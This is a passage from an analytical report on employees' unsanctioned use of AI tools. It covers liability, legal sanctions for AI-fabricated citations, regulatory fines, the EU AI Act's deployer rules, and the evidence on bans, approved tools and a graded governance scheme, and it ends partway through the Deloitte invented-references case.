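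An employer can avoid liability when an employee causes harm for personal reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. That reasoning is unlikely to protect an employer whose staff use AI to get their work done.

The customer would still have to show that someone was careless. Passing on an unchecked answer may well be careless whichever tool produced it, so whether the tool was approved matters little here too. The insurer's AI policy could help the customer, because US courts often accept a company's internal rules as evidence of what careful work requires. If the mistake is in work for a client, the client can usually rely on its contract with the firm and doesn't need vicarious liability. Deloitte Australia,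 for example, repaid part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references.

The customer could also sue the employee, but the employer has more money and usually insurance. The employee may be at greater risk if the employer tries to recover its loss from the employee. German courts divide the loss according to fault. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence or intent. Ignoring a clear ban could lead a court to find a higher degree of fault. But Germany's Federal Labor Court held in 2002 that someone who deliberately breaks an instruction has not necessarily caused the resulting damage deliberately.

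The lack of approval probably helps the AI provider most. In December 2024, OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe instructed them to check answers before relying on them and capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. Several providers promise business customers that they will cover certain copyright claims over AI output, but a company whose employee used a personal account has no contract to invoke. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not for financial losses caused by bad advice.

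### Discipline and professional duty

A firm may discipline an employee for using an unapproved tool even if the work is correct. When judging a dismissal, a British employment tribunal asks whether it was a reasonable response, which is harder to show if the rule was unclear or colleagues broke it openly without punishment. Most American employees have no comparable protection, because their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically prohibit.

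Professional bodies and courts judge the work itself, whether or not the employer approved the tool. Lawyers are the best-documented example because judges publish their reasons when a lawyer cites cases that don't exist. White & Case's *Verify, Guide, Train* (2026), a law firm's review of these rulings, finds that the lawyer who signs a filing remains responsible for checking its sources. It quotes *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), in which a federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who drafted the filing $3,000, even though he had used his own firm's AI platform, and fined two colleagues who had also signed it $1,000 each.

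A policy on checking AI output doesn't reliably protect a firm. On June 23, 2026, a New York appellate court sanctioned a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over a brief with fake citations in a trip-and-fall case, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, the lawyer admitted breaking his firm's policy that lawyers personally check AI-assisted work, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports. He couldn't recall which AI tool he had used, so his admission didn't establish where the fake cases came from.

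The law firm bore most of the penalty in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case decided in December 2025. The court ordered it to pay almost $50,000 and its lawyer to pay $10,000, according to JD Supra's *The Perils of Blind Faith in Artificial Intelligence*. The opposing side had identified 14 fabricated or misrepresented authorities. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the firm, which has about 440 lawyers, required anyone using AI in a brief to review the output "meticulously". The firm dismissed the lawyer, who had published a warning about unverified AI and whom another court had already sanctioned for a filing with at least 12 invalid citations.

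The firm's share of the total was about 83% in Illinois and 24% in New York. Klemchuk notes that the court in *Jordan* put much of its emphasis on the failure to disclose the full extent of the errors, which may explain part of the difference. In both cases the lawyers broke a rule about how to use AI, but they may have been allowed to use the tool itself. A lawyer who used a banned tool would presumably have fared no better.

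Supervisors can be responsible too. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which a junior lawyer apparently submitted an AI-written brief without checking it and then denied using AI. Her supervisor said he didn't know how to use AI and believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, a legal database. Both lawyers and the firm had breached the duty of competence. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a supervisor is also responsible for a colleague's misconduct if they learn of it in time to prevent or limit the damage and do nothing. A manager who knows that a team pastes unchecked AI text into filings could fall under that rule.

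Most office workers have no professional license to lose and no judge checking their work, so the closest thing they have to a professional duty is the set of rules their employer chooses to enforce.

### The messaging-app fines

The closest precedent for unsanctioned AI chats comes from Wall Street, where staff did business by text message on their own phones. Faegre Drinker's *16 “At One Blow”* (2022) identifies the US record-keeping provisions for brokers as section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such" for at least three years.

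In December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined JPMorgan Chase a combined $200 million for losing such messages, according to JD Supra. The SEC had opened a wider investigation that September. It asked firms to collect messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders, and found that staff had routinely discussed business by text from January 2018 to September 2021. Their employers had not preserved most of the messages.

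On September 27, 2022, the SEC (2022) announced settlements with 15 brokers and an affiliated investment adviser, who agreed to pay a total of more than $1.1 billion. Eight large banking groups, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Barclays, paid $125 million each, two others paid $50 million each, and one paid $10 million. Since the eight largest penalties were identical, they can hardly have been based on the number of messages each group had lost. The CFTC's penalties brought the round's total to $1.81 billion.

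Starting in fiscal year 2022, the SEC brought 95 actions over off-channel communications, with $2.3 billion in penalties. The SEC and CFTC together had imposed nearly $3.6 billion by the time Compliance Week published *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*.

The SEC did not need to show that any message concealed a fraud. It reasoned that investigators must be able to examine a firm's books to establish what happened, and that the missing messages had probably deprived them of evidence in other investigations. It also charged the brokers with failing to supervise their staff. The firms generally prohibited business on private channels, but supervisors and senior executives were among those who ignored the rule. The firms had to admit the violations and hire outside consultants to review their policies. Some then disciplined their staff, and Morgan Stanley reportedly fined individual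 employees, in some cases more than $1 million.

In April 2026, however, the SEC (2026), under new leadership, said these cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of resources and a misinterpretation of the law. The agency is therefore unlikely to pursue similar cases over AI chats soon. But its press release didn't repeal the record-keeping rule, and a later commission could return to the earlier view.

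The fines suggest that a ban gives a firm little protection if its managers ignore it, and that missing records can be costly even when nobody proves the conversations did harm. Both points apply to AI chats, with some differences. The SEC's cases concerned messages between people, so it is unclear whether a question typed into a chatbot counts as a communication about the broker's business. An email to a client clearly does, even if a chatbot drafted it, and a message that an AI agent sends to a client from an employee's personal account probably would. A text message also leaves a copy on the recipient's phone, which could expose the sender, whereas only the employee and the provider have copies of a chatbot conversation.

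Outside finance and a few other regulated industries, most companies have no duty to keep every business message. They may lose a lawsuit or fail an audit because an AI chat is missing, but no regulator would fine them for that alone.

### Who is the deployer under the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", but it is unsettled whether an employer is the deployer of a tool it never approved. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organization "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, did not change that definition, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

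The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain a deployer's "authority" over a system as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how people use it, which doesn't require technical control. Employees who act under their employer's instructions and control are not deployers in their own right. The guidelines don't address employees who act against instructions.

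The argument for treating the employer as the deployer starts from another passage of the guidelines, which treats use by anyone acting "on behalf or under the authority" of a professional deployer as that deployer's own use. An employee who writes the company's reports with ChatGPT acts on its behalf, and the company benefits. TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem* goes further, asserting that any organization whose employees use AI has a deployer's obligations, whether or not it sanctioned the tools.

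The argument against treating the employer as the deployer is that it never decided to use the system. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Fischer (2025), in *Who is a deployer within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, also reads "authority" as requiring some control over the system. The employee might then be the deployer, since the exception for personal use doesn't cover work. But a court seems unlikely to want to impose duties designed mainly for organizations on a single office worker.

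A company that knows its staff use a tool and lets them continue has come close to deciding to use it, so it would probably count as the deployer. A company that banned and blocked the tool has a much better argument that it is not the deployer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The answer already matters for publishing. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The answer will matter more for uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the duties for uses of this kind until December 2, 2027. Deployers will then have to assign trained people to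 oversee these systems, which a company can't do for a chatbot it doesn't know a recruiter is using. They will also have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control, so the duty wouldn't cover logs in a recruiter's personal account that the company can't reach.

The recruiter could also trigger Article 25, which places the much heavier duties of a provider on someone who changes the intended purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear, too, whether pasting CVs into a chatbot is enough to change its purpose.

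The Act's duty to train staff in AI, known as the AI literacy duty, has been relaxed. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, as far as they could. They must now take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the duty remains binding. It covers staff and others who use AI systems on the organization's behalf, so the uncertainty about unapproved tools applies here too. But almost any large company has approved some AI system, which is enough to make it a deployer.

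Neglecting the AI literacy duty could also weaken a company's defense in other disputes. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, and advises organizations to record their training. An insurer that never taught its staff that chatbots invent answers, for example, would find it harder to blame an employee for believing an invented answer. *Shadow AI Governance* (Saxena, 2026) goes too far in arguing that rules like this one make a passive approach to corporate policy legally untenable, since the article now calls only for supportive measures.

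### Bank rules on models

Bank regulators have long expected banks to control the models behind their decisions, but in the United States those expectations no longer cover AI assistants. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, and the Federal Reserve issued the new version in its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes new guidance that defines a model as a complex quantitative method applying statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The guidance leaves out simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

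Banks still have to manage the risks of AI under their general duties, as Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The exclusion also covers only the AI model, not everything employees make with it. If an analyst asks ChatGPT to write code that estimates how much a trading position might lose, the code is a model under the guidance, as JPMorgan's error-prone value-at-risk calculation would be, even though it ran in Excel. The guidance doesn't apply if the analyst only asks ChatGPT to summarize the position. The agencies plan to ask banks and others for information about AI in model risk management, so the gap may not last.

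Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, took a broader view in its own principles, SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. The definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it could include a language model that grades loan applications in words. These banks must keep an inventory of their models and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. An employee's private chatbot would not be in the inventory, and the principles don't specify whether a bank that never knew about the tool has failed to comply. Under separate rules, regulators can act against a senior manager personally for a breach in their area if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager who had heard about widespread unsanctioned use and done nothing would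 have trouble arguing that they had taken such steps.

### Does the blame fall on the nearest employee?

The firm is often legally liable, but the blame may fall elsewhere. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human closest to it, even if that person had little control over what it did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, many people blamed the operators, though a light on their control panel had suggested that an open valve was closed.

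The argument applies less well to unsanctioned AI use. The operators at Three Mile Island did not choose their control panel, whereas an employee who opens ChatGPT against the rules has chosen the tool, the question and whether to check the answer. That seems like a reason to hold the employee responsible, and the case for blame is strong if they knew the rule existed to prevent this kind of mistake.

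The case for blaming the employee is weaker if they could not have noticed the mistake. People tend to miss AI errors that look plausible. If an assistant misreads 03/04/2026, meaning April 3, as March 4, the analyst using it sees an ordinary date. We usually blame people for outcomes they could foresee and control. The employee chose to use the tool but had much less control over whether a particular answer was wrong.

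Managers who tolerate unsanctioned AI use share the blame when it goes wrong, because they often knew about it and could have changed the conditions that caused it, such as the tight deadlines and outdated systems that the CSIRO interviewees described. A manager who sets a deadline that staff can meet only with a chatbot, and who knows they are using one, has contributed to any mistake that results. Managers who don't know because their staff hide it are much less to blame, unless staff hide it because those managers punish anyone who admits it.

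A manager's failure to act doesn't make an employee's unchecked figure less careless, and both can be fully responsible for their own part. In practice, the manager's part can be harder to prove. If the only evidence is an employee's name on a document, an investigation will identify the employee but may never identify the manager who said "just get it done".

Senior leaders are sometimes blamed. After West Midlands Police relied on a football match that Copilot had invented, public criticism centered on the chief constable, more because he had falsely denied that AI was involved than because of the search itself. He retired within days of correcting his account.

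### Do vague policies push risk downward?

A policy can also leave employees with the blame by requiring work they have no time to do. Suppose a report takes four hours by hand. An AI assistant drafts it in one hour, and checking every figure takes two more. An employee who follows a rule to "verify all AI output" saves one hour, and one who ignores it saves three. If managers set deadlines that assume everyone saves three hours, nobody can meet them and follow the rule. The firm gains the extra two hours on every unchecked report, and when one goes wrong, it can say that the employee broke the policy.

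A rule such as "use AI responsibly" has a similar effect, because the firm can decide after a mistake what responsible use would have been. Saying nothing also leaves employees guessing, as many AI users in the Melbourne survey were. This can happen without bad faith, since a manager may write a vague rule because the technology changes too fast for a precise one.

The legal cases suggest that vague policies do little to reduce a firm's liability to outsiders. The Illinois firm had told its lawyers to review AI output meticulously and still paid five times as much as the lawyer. The banks had rules against private messaging and were fined anyway. Inside the firm, however, vague policies can make it easier to blame an employee, and the person deciding the punishment may also have set the employee's deadline.

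How well a vague policy protects the employer depends on employment law. If an employee can challenge a dismissal, vagueness can hurt the employer, who has to convince a tribunal that the employee knew, or should have known, what the rule prohibited. A vague policy is much less of a problem for employers that can dismiss people for almost any reason, as in most of the United States.

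## Do bans, approved tools or training reduce unsanctioned use?

Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how organizations respond to shadow IT, mostly by asking managers. Their work suggests ways to handle unsanctioned AI use, but they have seldom measured whether a response reduced shadow IT. Newer evidence on AI comes from national bans on ChatGPT and from security companies' records.

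### What shadow IT research found

The broadest summary, *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), reviews 107 works published since 2000. It concludes that a complete ban does not seem reasonable, except for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, because shadow IT has benefits and a ban could hurt employees' motivation and willingness to try new ideas. About half of the works drew on case interviews, so this conclusion is closer to informed opinion than to a measured effect.

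The review also casts doubt on two popular remedies. One work it covers suggests that employees who know more about the risks may not use less shadow IT. Another, by Haag and co-authors, found that people who used shadow systems and people who didn't considered the official system equally useful. Haag and co-authors therefore doubted that improving the official system would stop people from using shadow systems.

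Györy, Cleven and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Shadows*, interviewed a senior manager, usually the head of IT, at each of ten Swiss and German organizations. In some, the IT department controlled all technology, and a government body had dismissed two people in one year for installing their own software. A university department with 150 users let staff choose nearly everything and relied on them to secure their own computers. Between these extremes, a bank with 22,000 users encouraged staff to build their own tools within set limits and had a budget for taking over scripts that became critical to the business.

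Györy and colleagues did not measure whether any of these approaches reduced shadow IT. They also did part of the research in the interest of Salesforce, which sells online software that business units can buy without their IT department.

Canale and Soulis cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems after organizations discovered them. The organizations phased out or replaced 15 of the systems and kept 12, eight of them under the business unit that had introduced them. They usually dropped a system only if it both had technical faults and depended too heavily on particular people or suppliers. Widely used systems were hard to remove, and only two of the eight largest disappeared. One was a file-sharing service that had many users but few connections to other systems.

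ChatGPT in a browser resembles that file-sharing service, so replacing it with an approved assistant should be technically easy, though this won't remove text that employees have already copied into reports. Scripts and agents are more like the other systems in the study because other work may depend on them and, unlike a chat, they can be taken over by someone else.

Freedom within limits also needs adapting for AI. The organizations that Györy and colleagues studied mostly set limits by type of technology, so staff might choose their own laptop but not their own software. The same AI assistant can reword an invitation or decide an insurance claim, so the limits have to depend on the task and the data.

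### Does blocking work?

The best evidence that bans on AI tools work comes from the one operator in the CSIRO interviews that reported no unsanctioned use. It had blocked public assistants early in ChatGPT's rise. The timing may have mattered, because staff at other operators kept habits they had formed before an approved tool arrived. But this is one manager's account, and the manager might not have noticed if staff had all switched to using the tools on their phones.

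Another operator banned all public tools after providing an approved tool. It was among the 26 that reported unsanctioned use, though that use may have come before the ban. An interviewee in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study pointed out that staff can always photograph their screens.

Netskope, a security company whose products block AI websites, calls blocking "very effective" in its 2026 Cloud and Threat Report. The number of AI applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the average organization's staff used only eight, up from six. This is weak evidence that blocking works, because the number in use would stay low even without blocking if most people want only ChatGPT, Gemini and a few others. The count also doesn't show how many people use each application.

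National bans come closer to an experiment. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the data protection authority intervened. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. It found that Italians searched more for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymous network. Individual productivity recovered fairly quickly, which suggests that many people soon regained access to ChatGPT.

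*Beyond Code* (2025), which examines how language models affect software development, also found that VPN searches rose during a ban and fell back afterwards. The researchers analyzed only the first week of the ban, because later workarounds would have made its effect look smaller. Searches are an indirect measure of VPN use, since people who look up VPNs may not use one.

*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) compared scientific papers from countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT. It found no evidence that restrictions reduced use, and scientists generally used ChatGPT more for writing in countries where it was prohibited. Scientists there may have had more to gain, for instance if more of them wrote in English as a foreign language, so the comparison doesn't show that bans increase use. It does suggest that determined users can get around bans.

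Employers can dismiss people who break a ban, a threat that ordinary users didn't face under Italy's national ban. But an employer's ban is easier to get around, since an employee needs only a phone and Italian users needed a VPN. A workplace ban will probably stop some people and make the others' use harder to detect.

Whether a ban on public AI assistants reduces leaks depends on how many the employer could otherwise have caught. Suppose staff try to paste 300 confidential documents a month into these assistants on work computers, and data loss prevention software stops 60% of them. Then 120 get out. If a ban stops half of the attempts and the other half move to phones, where the software doesn't work, 150 get out. The ban reduces leaks only if it stops more than 60% of the attempts. Moving a long document to a phone takes effort, so a ban could well reduce leaks of large files but not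 leaks through short questions.

Blocking AI websites can also fail to prevent a repeat of the incident that prompted it. Bello and Hastings describe a community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. After disclosing the incident in 2026, the bank blocked unapproved AI websites and tightened access to data. The block would not stop the same upload from a personal device on another network, though the tighter access might keep customer data off that device.

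### A model in which bans can't work

Canale and Soulis write that "prohibition alone does not solve the problem" and cite a model by Bello and Hastings as evidence. In that model, a ban leaves an organization about as exposed as doing nothing, but this result follows from how Bello and Hastings define a ban.

For each of their five levels of governance, they count how many of seven families of technical control are active. These include data loss prevention and web filters. The lowest level, "prohibition", consists of a policy with no technical controls, so its coverage score is 0 out of 7. The model then calculates a "framework gap", which is the share of recommended AI safeguards that the organization can't enforce on personal accounts:

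gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × active control families ÷ 7)

The starting gap of 0.77 rests on the assumption that only a quarter of the safeguards official frameworks offer on paper still work when employees own the accounts. Under a ban, no control families are active, so the term in brackets equals 1 and the gap must equal the starting gap. The model has no separate level for an organization that does nothing.

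| Level | Active control families, of 7 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| Optimized | 7 | 0.08 |
| Ban enforced with a web filter (not a level in the model) | 1 | 0.67 |

The last row shows how much a ban's score depends on how a ban is defined. Most employers that seriously ban AI tools also block the websites, which the model counts as a technical control. Counting that control would raise a ban's score to that of the awareness level. But none of the model's variables represents how many employees stop using AI when their employer forbids it, which is the main question.

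Bello and Hastings varied the assumption behind the starting gap and the weights in a related overall score. The gap under prohibition ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, and governance improved at every higher level each time. They did not vary the assumption that a ban has no technical controls, and they acknowledge that coverage rises "by construction". But they write in their abstract that the results "demonstrated" the weakness of prohibition, and Canale and Soulis repeat this as something the model "finds". The model can't show that prohibition is weak or that the higher levels work, because the scores for both follow from the same formula.

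### Do approved tools displace personal accounts?

Many of the Australian operators relied on approved assistants to draw staff away from public ones. One interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less". Security companies' usage records now allow a rough check of that expectation.

At Netskope's customers, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in the year to October 2025. The share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, and the share who switched between the two rose from 4% to 9%. The share using only personal accounts therefore fell from 74% to 38%.

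Netskope also reports that the number of people using AI applications tripled in the average organization over the same year, so the number with personal accounts rose even though their share fell from 78% to 47%. An organization that grew from 100 AI users to 300 would have gone from 78 users with personal accounts to 141, an increase of about 80%.

Netskope's figures for Europe make this clearer because they include the share of all staff who use AI. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports the figures in the first three rows of the table. The last two rows are products of those figures.

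| Netskope's European customers | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI applications | 35% | 65% |
| AI users with personal accounts | 79% | 43% |
| AI users with company accounts | 28% | 72% |
| All staff with personal accounts (calculated) | 28% | 28% |
| All staff with company accounts (calculated) | 10% | 47% |

Approved accounts brought in many new users, but in these figures the share of all staff with personal AI accounts did not change.

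Company accounts may still have prevented an increase. If 79% of AI users had still been on personal accounts in 2026, those users would have made up 51% of staff instead of 28%. But many of the new users might not have used AI at all if their employer had not supplied it. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell from the records. Employers may also have blocked personal accounts while introducing company ones, which would make the effects of the two measures hard to separate.

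Netskope's more recent findings, reported by IT Brief Australia, suggest that the fall in personal use leveled off around March 2026 and then began to reverse. About 30% of AI users were using only personal applications and another 14% were using both personal and company ones, for a total of 44%. Akamai, another security company, found that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts (Gomez, 2026, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*). Neither figure shows how much of this use was for work or broke a rule.

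The approved tool did not fully replace unsanctioned use at the Australian operators either, partly because some staff found it lacking. This seems to conflict with Haag and co-authors' finding about official systems, but both could be true. Some people use unsanctioned tools because the official one is worse, while others find the official one good enough but prefer the tool they know. A better approved assistant would win over only the first group.

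An employer could test fairly cheaply whether an approved assistant displaces unsanctioned tools. Companies often hand out licenses in stages, so an employer could choose the order of departments at random and compare visits to personal AI accounts between departments that have the assistant and those still waiting. Visit counts would miss phone use, so the employer would also need an anonymous survey.

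### Training, amnesty and disclosure rules

The evidence that training reduces unsanctioned use is weaker than training's popularity suggests. Lenovo's survey found that 31% of AI users got no training from their employer, and half of all employees said better training would help them get more value from AI, according to Help Net Security. In the same survey, 74% said that more or better cybersecurity training would reassure them. These opinions don't show that trained employees use fewer unapproved tools. In the Melbourne survey, trained employees reported more misuse than untrained ones, possibly because they knew the rules.

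Training may also cover the wrong subject. Many of the Australian operators had mandatory courses on generative AI, but the courses concentrated on handling data and rarely mentioned unsanctioned use. An employee could finish one knowing not to paste customer records into ChatGPT but not whether ChatGPT was allowed for anything else. Courses that explain which uses are allowed should at least reduce accidental rule-breaking, but they will do less to stop employees who know the rules and are under deadline pressure.

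An amnesty lets employees admit to past unsanctioned use without punishment. The argument for it comes from security agencies' advice against blame, and it is plausible because an amnesty reduces what employees lose by admitting use. As an invented example, suppose an employee who admits using AI loses 8 points from a reprimand and 2 from colleagues' lower trust, while one who is caught loses 20. A purely self-interested employee would then stay quiet if the chance of discovery were below 50%. An amnesty removes the reprimand, which lowers that threshold to 10%. It could therefore help without persuading everyone, since the chance of discovery for an employee using a private phone may be below even 10%.

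Before the amnesty, the company should decide who will assess the admissions and what it will do about the tools people reveal. If an employee admits to having pasted patients' records into a personal account, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach may start to run, and the company may need to ask for details that the employee would rather not give. In the study of 27 shadow systems, one firm replaced an employee's unofficial database but involved its creator in building the new system, and the creator was willing to share what they knew.

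There is better experimental evidence on rules that require employees to disclose AI use, but it is discouraging. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost trust in those who disclosed AI use even when disclosure was mandatory. A rule can still help employees who say nothing because nobody has asked, as was true of many freelancers. The absence of a penalty among Microsoft's engineers suggests that such rules will work best where managers use AI openly.

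### A graded scheme

A single rule for all AI use either forbids harmless tasks or permits dangerous ones. Klotz and colleagues point out that organizations need to sort shadow systems, for example by how critical they are, before choosing how to govern them. For AI, the two most useful criteria are what data goes into the tool and who relies on its output. These criteria lead to three sets of rules.

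Under a free-use policy, employees may use any assistant the company hasn't specifically blocked, even through a personal account, if they enter nothing confidential and nobody will base a decision on the answer. They don't have to ask or report it. This permits much of the use that is now unsanctioned, so people have less to hide and security staff have fewer trivial cases to pursue.

Under an approved-account rule, employees must use the company's account whenever they enter personal data, client information or trade secrets. The company's contract then governs how the provider handles that data. The rule works only if the approved assistant can do the job, so the company also has to fix the shortcomings that staff report.

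If the result will be used in a decision that commits the company or affects someone's money or rights, the team registers the task and names the tool, the person responsible and the person who checks the work. The checker must be someone who didn't produce the work, and must compare it with the source documents because a second AI assistant may repeat the first one's mistake. Confidential data still has to go through the approved account.

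The register lists tasks, such as "summarizing medical reports for injury claims", rather than products. Employees also shouldn't rate the risk of their own work, because managers who rated their own spreadsheets reported mostly negligible risk. Employees can tell much more easily whether a file contains a customer's name than whether it is risky.

The company should classify an agent by everything it can reach, whatever the employee asks it to do, because an agent can open files that its user never meant to share. An agent that only renames photos needs an approved account if it can open the customer database, and any agent that can send payments needs registration.

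### The scheme in a claims department

Suppose an insurer's claims department has 60 employees who use AI 1,000 times a week. The numbers are invented, but the tasks are ordinary.

| Task | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a team training day | Free use | No confidential data and no decision |
| Asking what a term in building surveys means | Free use | General knowledge, as long as no claim turns on the answer |
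| Summarizing a claimant's medical report for the file | Approved account | Health data goes in |
| Drafting a letter that asks for missing receipts | Approved account | The claimant's name and claim go in |
| Checking whether a policy covers flood damage | Registered use | The answer determines whether the insurer pays |
| Recommending that the insurer reject a claim | Registered use | The claimant could lose money |

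If 600 of the 1,000 uses are unrestricted, 340 need only an approved account and 60 need registration, the department has 60 uses to check each week. At 15 minutes each, that takes 15 hours, less than half of one person's time. Checking all 1,000 would take 250 hours, more than six people's time, and staff would soon start skipping the checks.

If 5% of the registered answers are wrong, the department produces three errors a week. A checker who finds 60% of them, the average in the spreadsheet experiments, will miss about one. For large claims or rejections, the insurer may want a second check by someone who hasn't seen the first checker's conclusion.

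Some tasks will also move from one rule to another as people use the output differently. The medical summary in the table starts as a note for the file and needs only an approved account. If claims handlers begin to decide cases from the summary without opening the report it summarizes, it has become part of the decision, and the team should register it. A manager is more likely to notice this by asking handlers how they reached a few recent decisions than by reading the register.

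The scheme as a whole is untested, and its weakest point is probably the approved account. Suppose the company's assistant can't read scanned documents and most medical reports arrive as scans. A handler with 40 cases waiting may use a private phone to photograph a report and have ChatGPT summarize it. The department can discipline the handler, but some of the other 59 employees will probably do the same until the insurer provides a tool that reads scans.

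## Is centrally governed deployment safer?

Centrally governed deployment probably protects company data better than unsanctioned use and makes mistakes easier to trace, but nobody knows whether it leads to fewer mistakes. No study found so far directly compares error or incident rates for the two. The closest evidence comes from official roll-outs, a few public failures, and surveys of workers whose employers took different approaches.

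In the table, "measured" means researchers counted something in real workplaces, "inferred" means the entry follows from how the tools, contracts or models work, and "unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

| | Unsanctioned use | Centrally governed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of errors | Unknown | Unknown, though 22% of users in one pilot noticed false information (measured) |
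| Worst shared error | Somewhat smaller, because staff use different tools (inferred) | Larger, because one fault can reach everyone (inferred) |
| Data exposure | Higher, because providers may keep chats and train on them (inferred); harm done is unknown | Lower, because contracts limit what providers do (inferred); harm done is unknown |
| Tracing and correcting mistakes | Poor, because the employer can't open the chats (inferred) | Better if the employer logs prompts and answers (inferred) |
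| Speed of finding useful applications | 41% of workers tried chatbots without any employer initiative (measured); the value of their uses is unknown | 93% tried them with encouragement, a company tool and training (measured); the value of their uses is unknown |

### Does governance reduce errors?

A company's assistant often runs on the same models as the public one, so it will lead to fewer mistakes only if staff use it better. Training might help them do so. Researchers at the University of Melbourne report that AI literacy and training are associated with fewer errors, although their survey also found more misuse among trained employees. However, employees' reports of their own mistakes are weak evidence, because people who don't check their work don't see their errors.

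The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looks more closely at errors in an approved tool. The department gave 1,000 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, from October to December 2024. About 70% had volunteered, and the department picked the rest at random. It asked them all to keep a diary for one week, and 32% returned one.

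Of these roughly 300 people, 22% had come across false information that Copilot presented as fact, and 43% had not. The rest were unsure, hadn't used Copilot or didn't answer. The 22% is not an error rate, because someone who asked two questions counts the same as someone who asked 200, and anyone who believed the false information is left out.

Staff checked Copilot's output unevenly. For 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, they spent less time checking than they would have without it. In 15% of data analysis tasks, they either didn't check the output or couldn't compare the time. Some interviewees were less thorough if they didn't plan to share the result. The pilot didn't compare them with staff who used personal accounts, so it can't show whether approval made checking better or worse.

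An employer that introduced its assistant to departments in random order, to see whether it displaces personal accounts, could also compare error rates. Reviewers who didn't know which departments had the assistant would recheck a sample of finished work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, they would need about 6,700 figures each from departments with and without the assistant, assuming errors are independent. At a minute per figure, that would take about 220 hours. A large company could spare that time, so the lack of such a study probably reflects a lack of interest more than difficulty.

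### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, although the firm had its own approved AI tool, trained staff and a rule about checking. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

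The department had agreed that Deloitte could use one AI tool, to analyze the system's code. The tool relied on an OpenAI model and ran on the department's own cloud account, under the department's license. Deloitte later explained, in a letter that the Department of Finance released, that its team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, at the end of the project. The team used them to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

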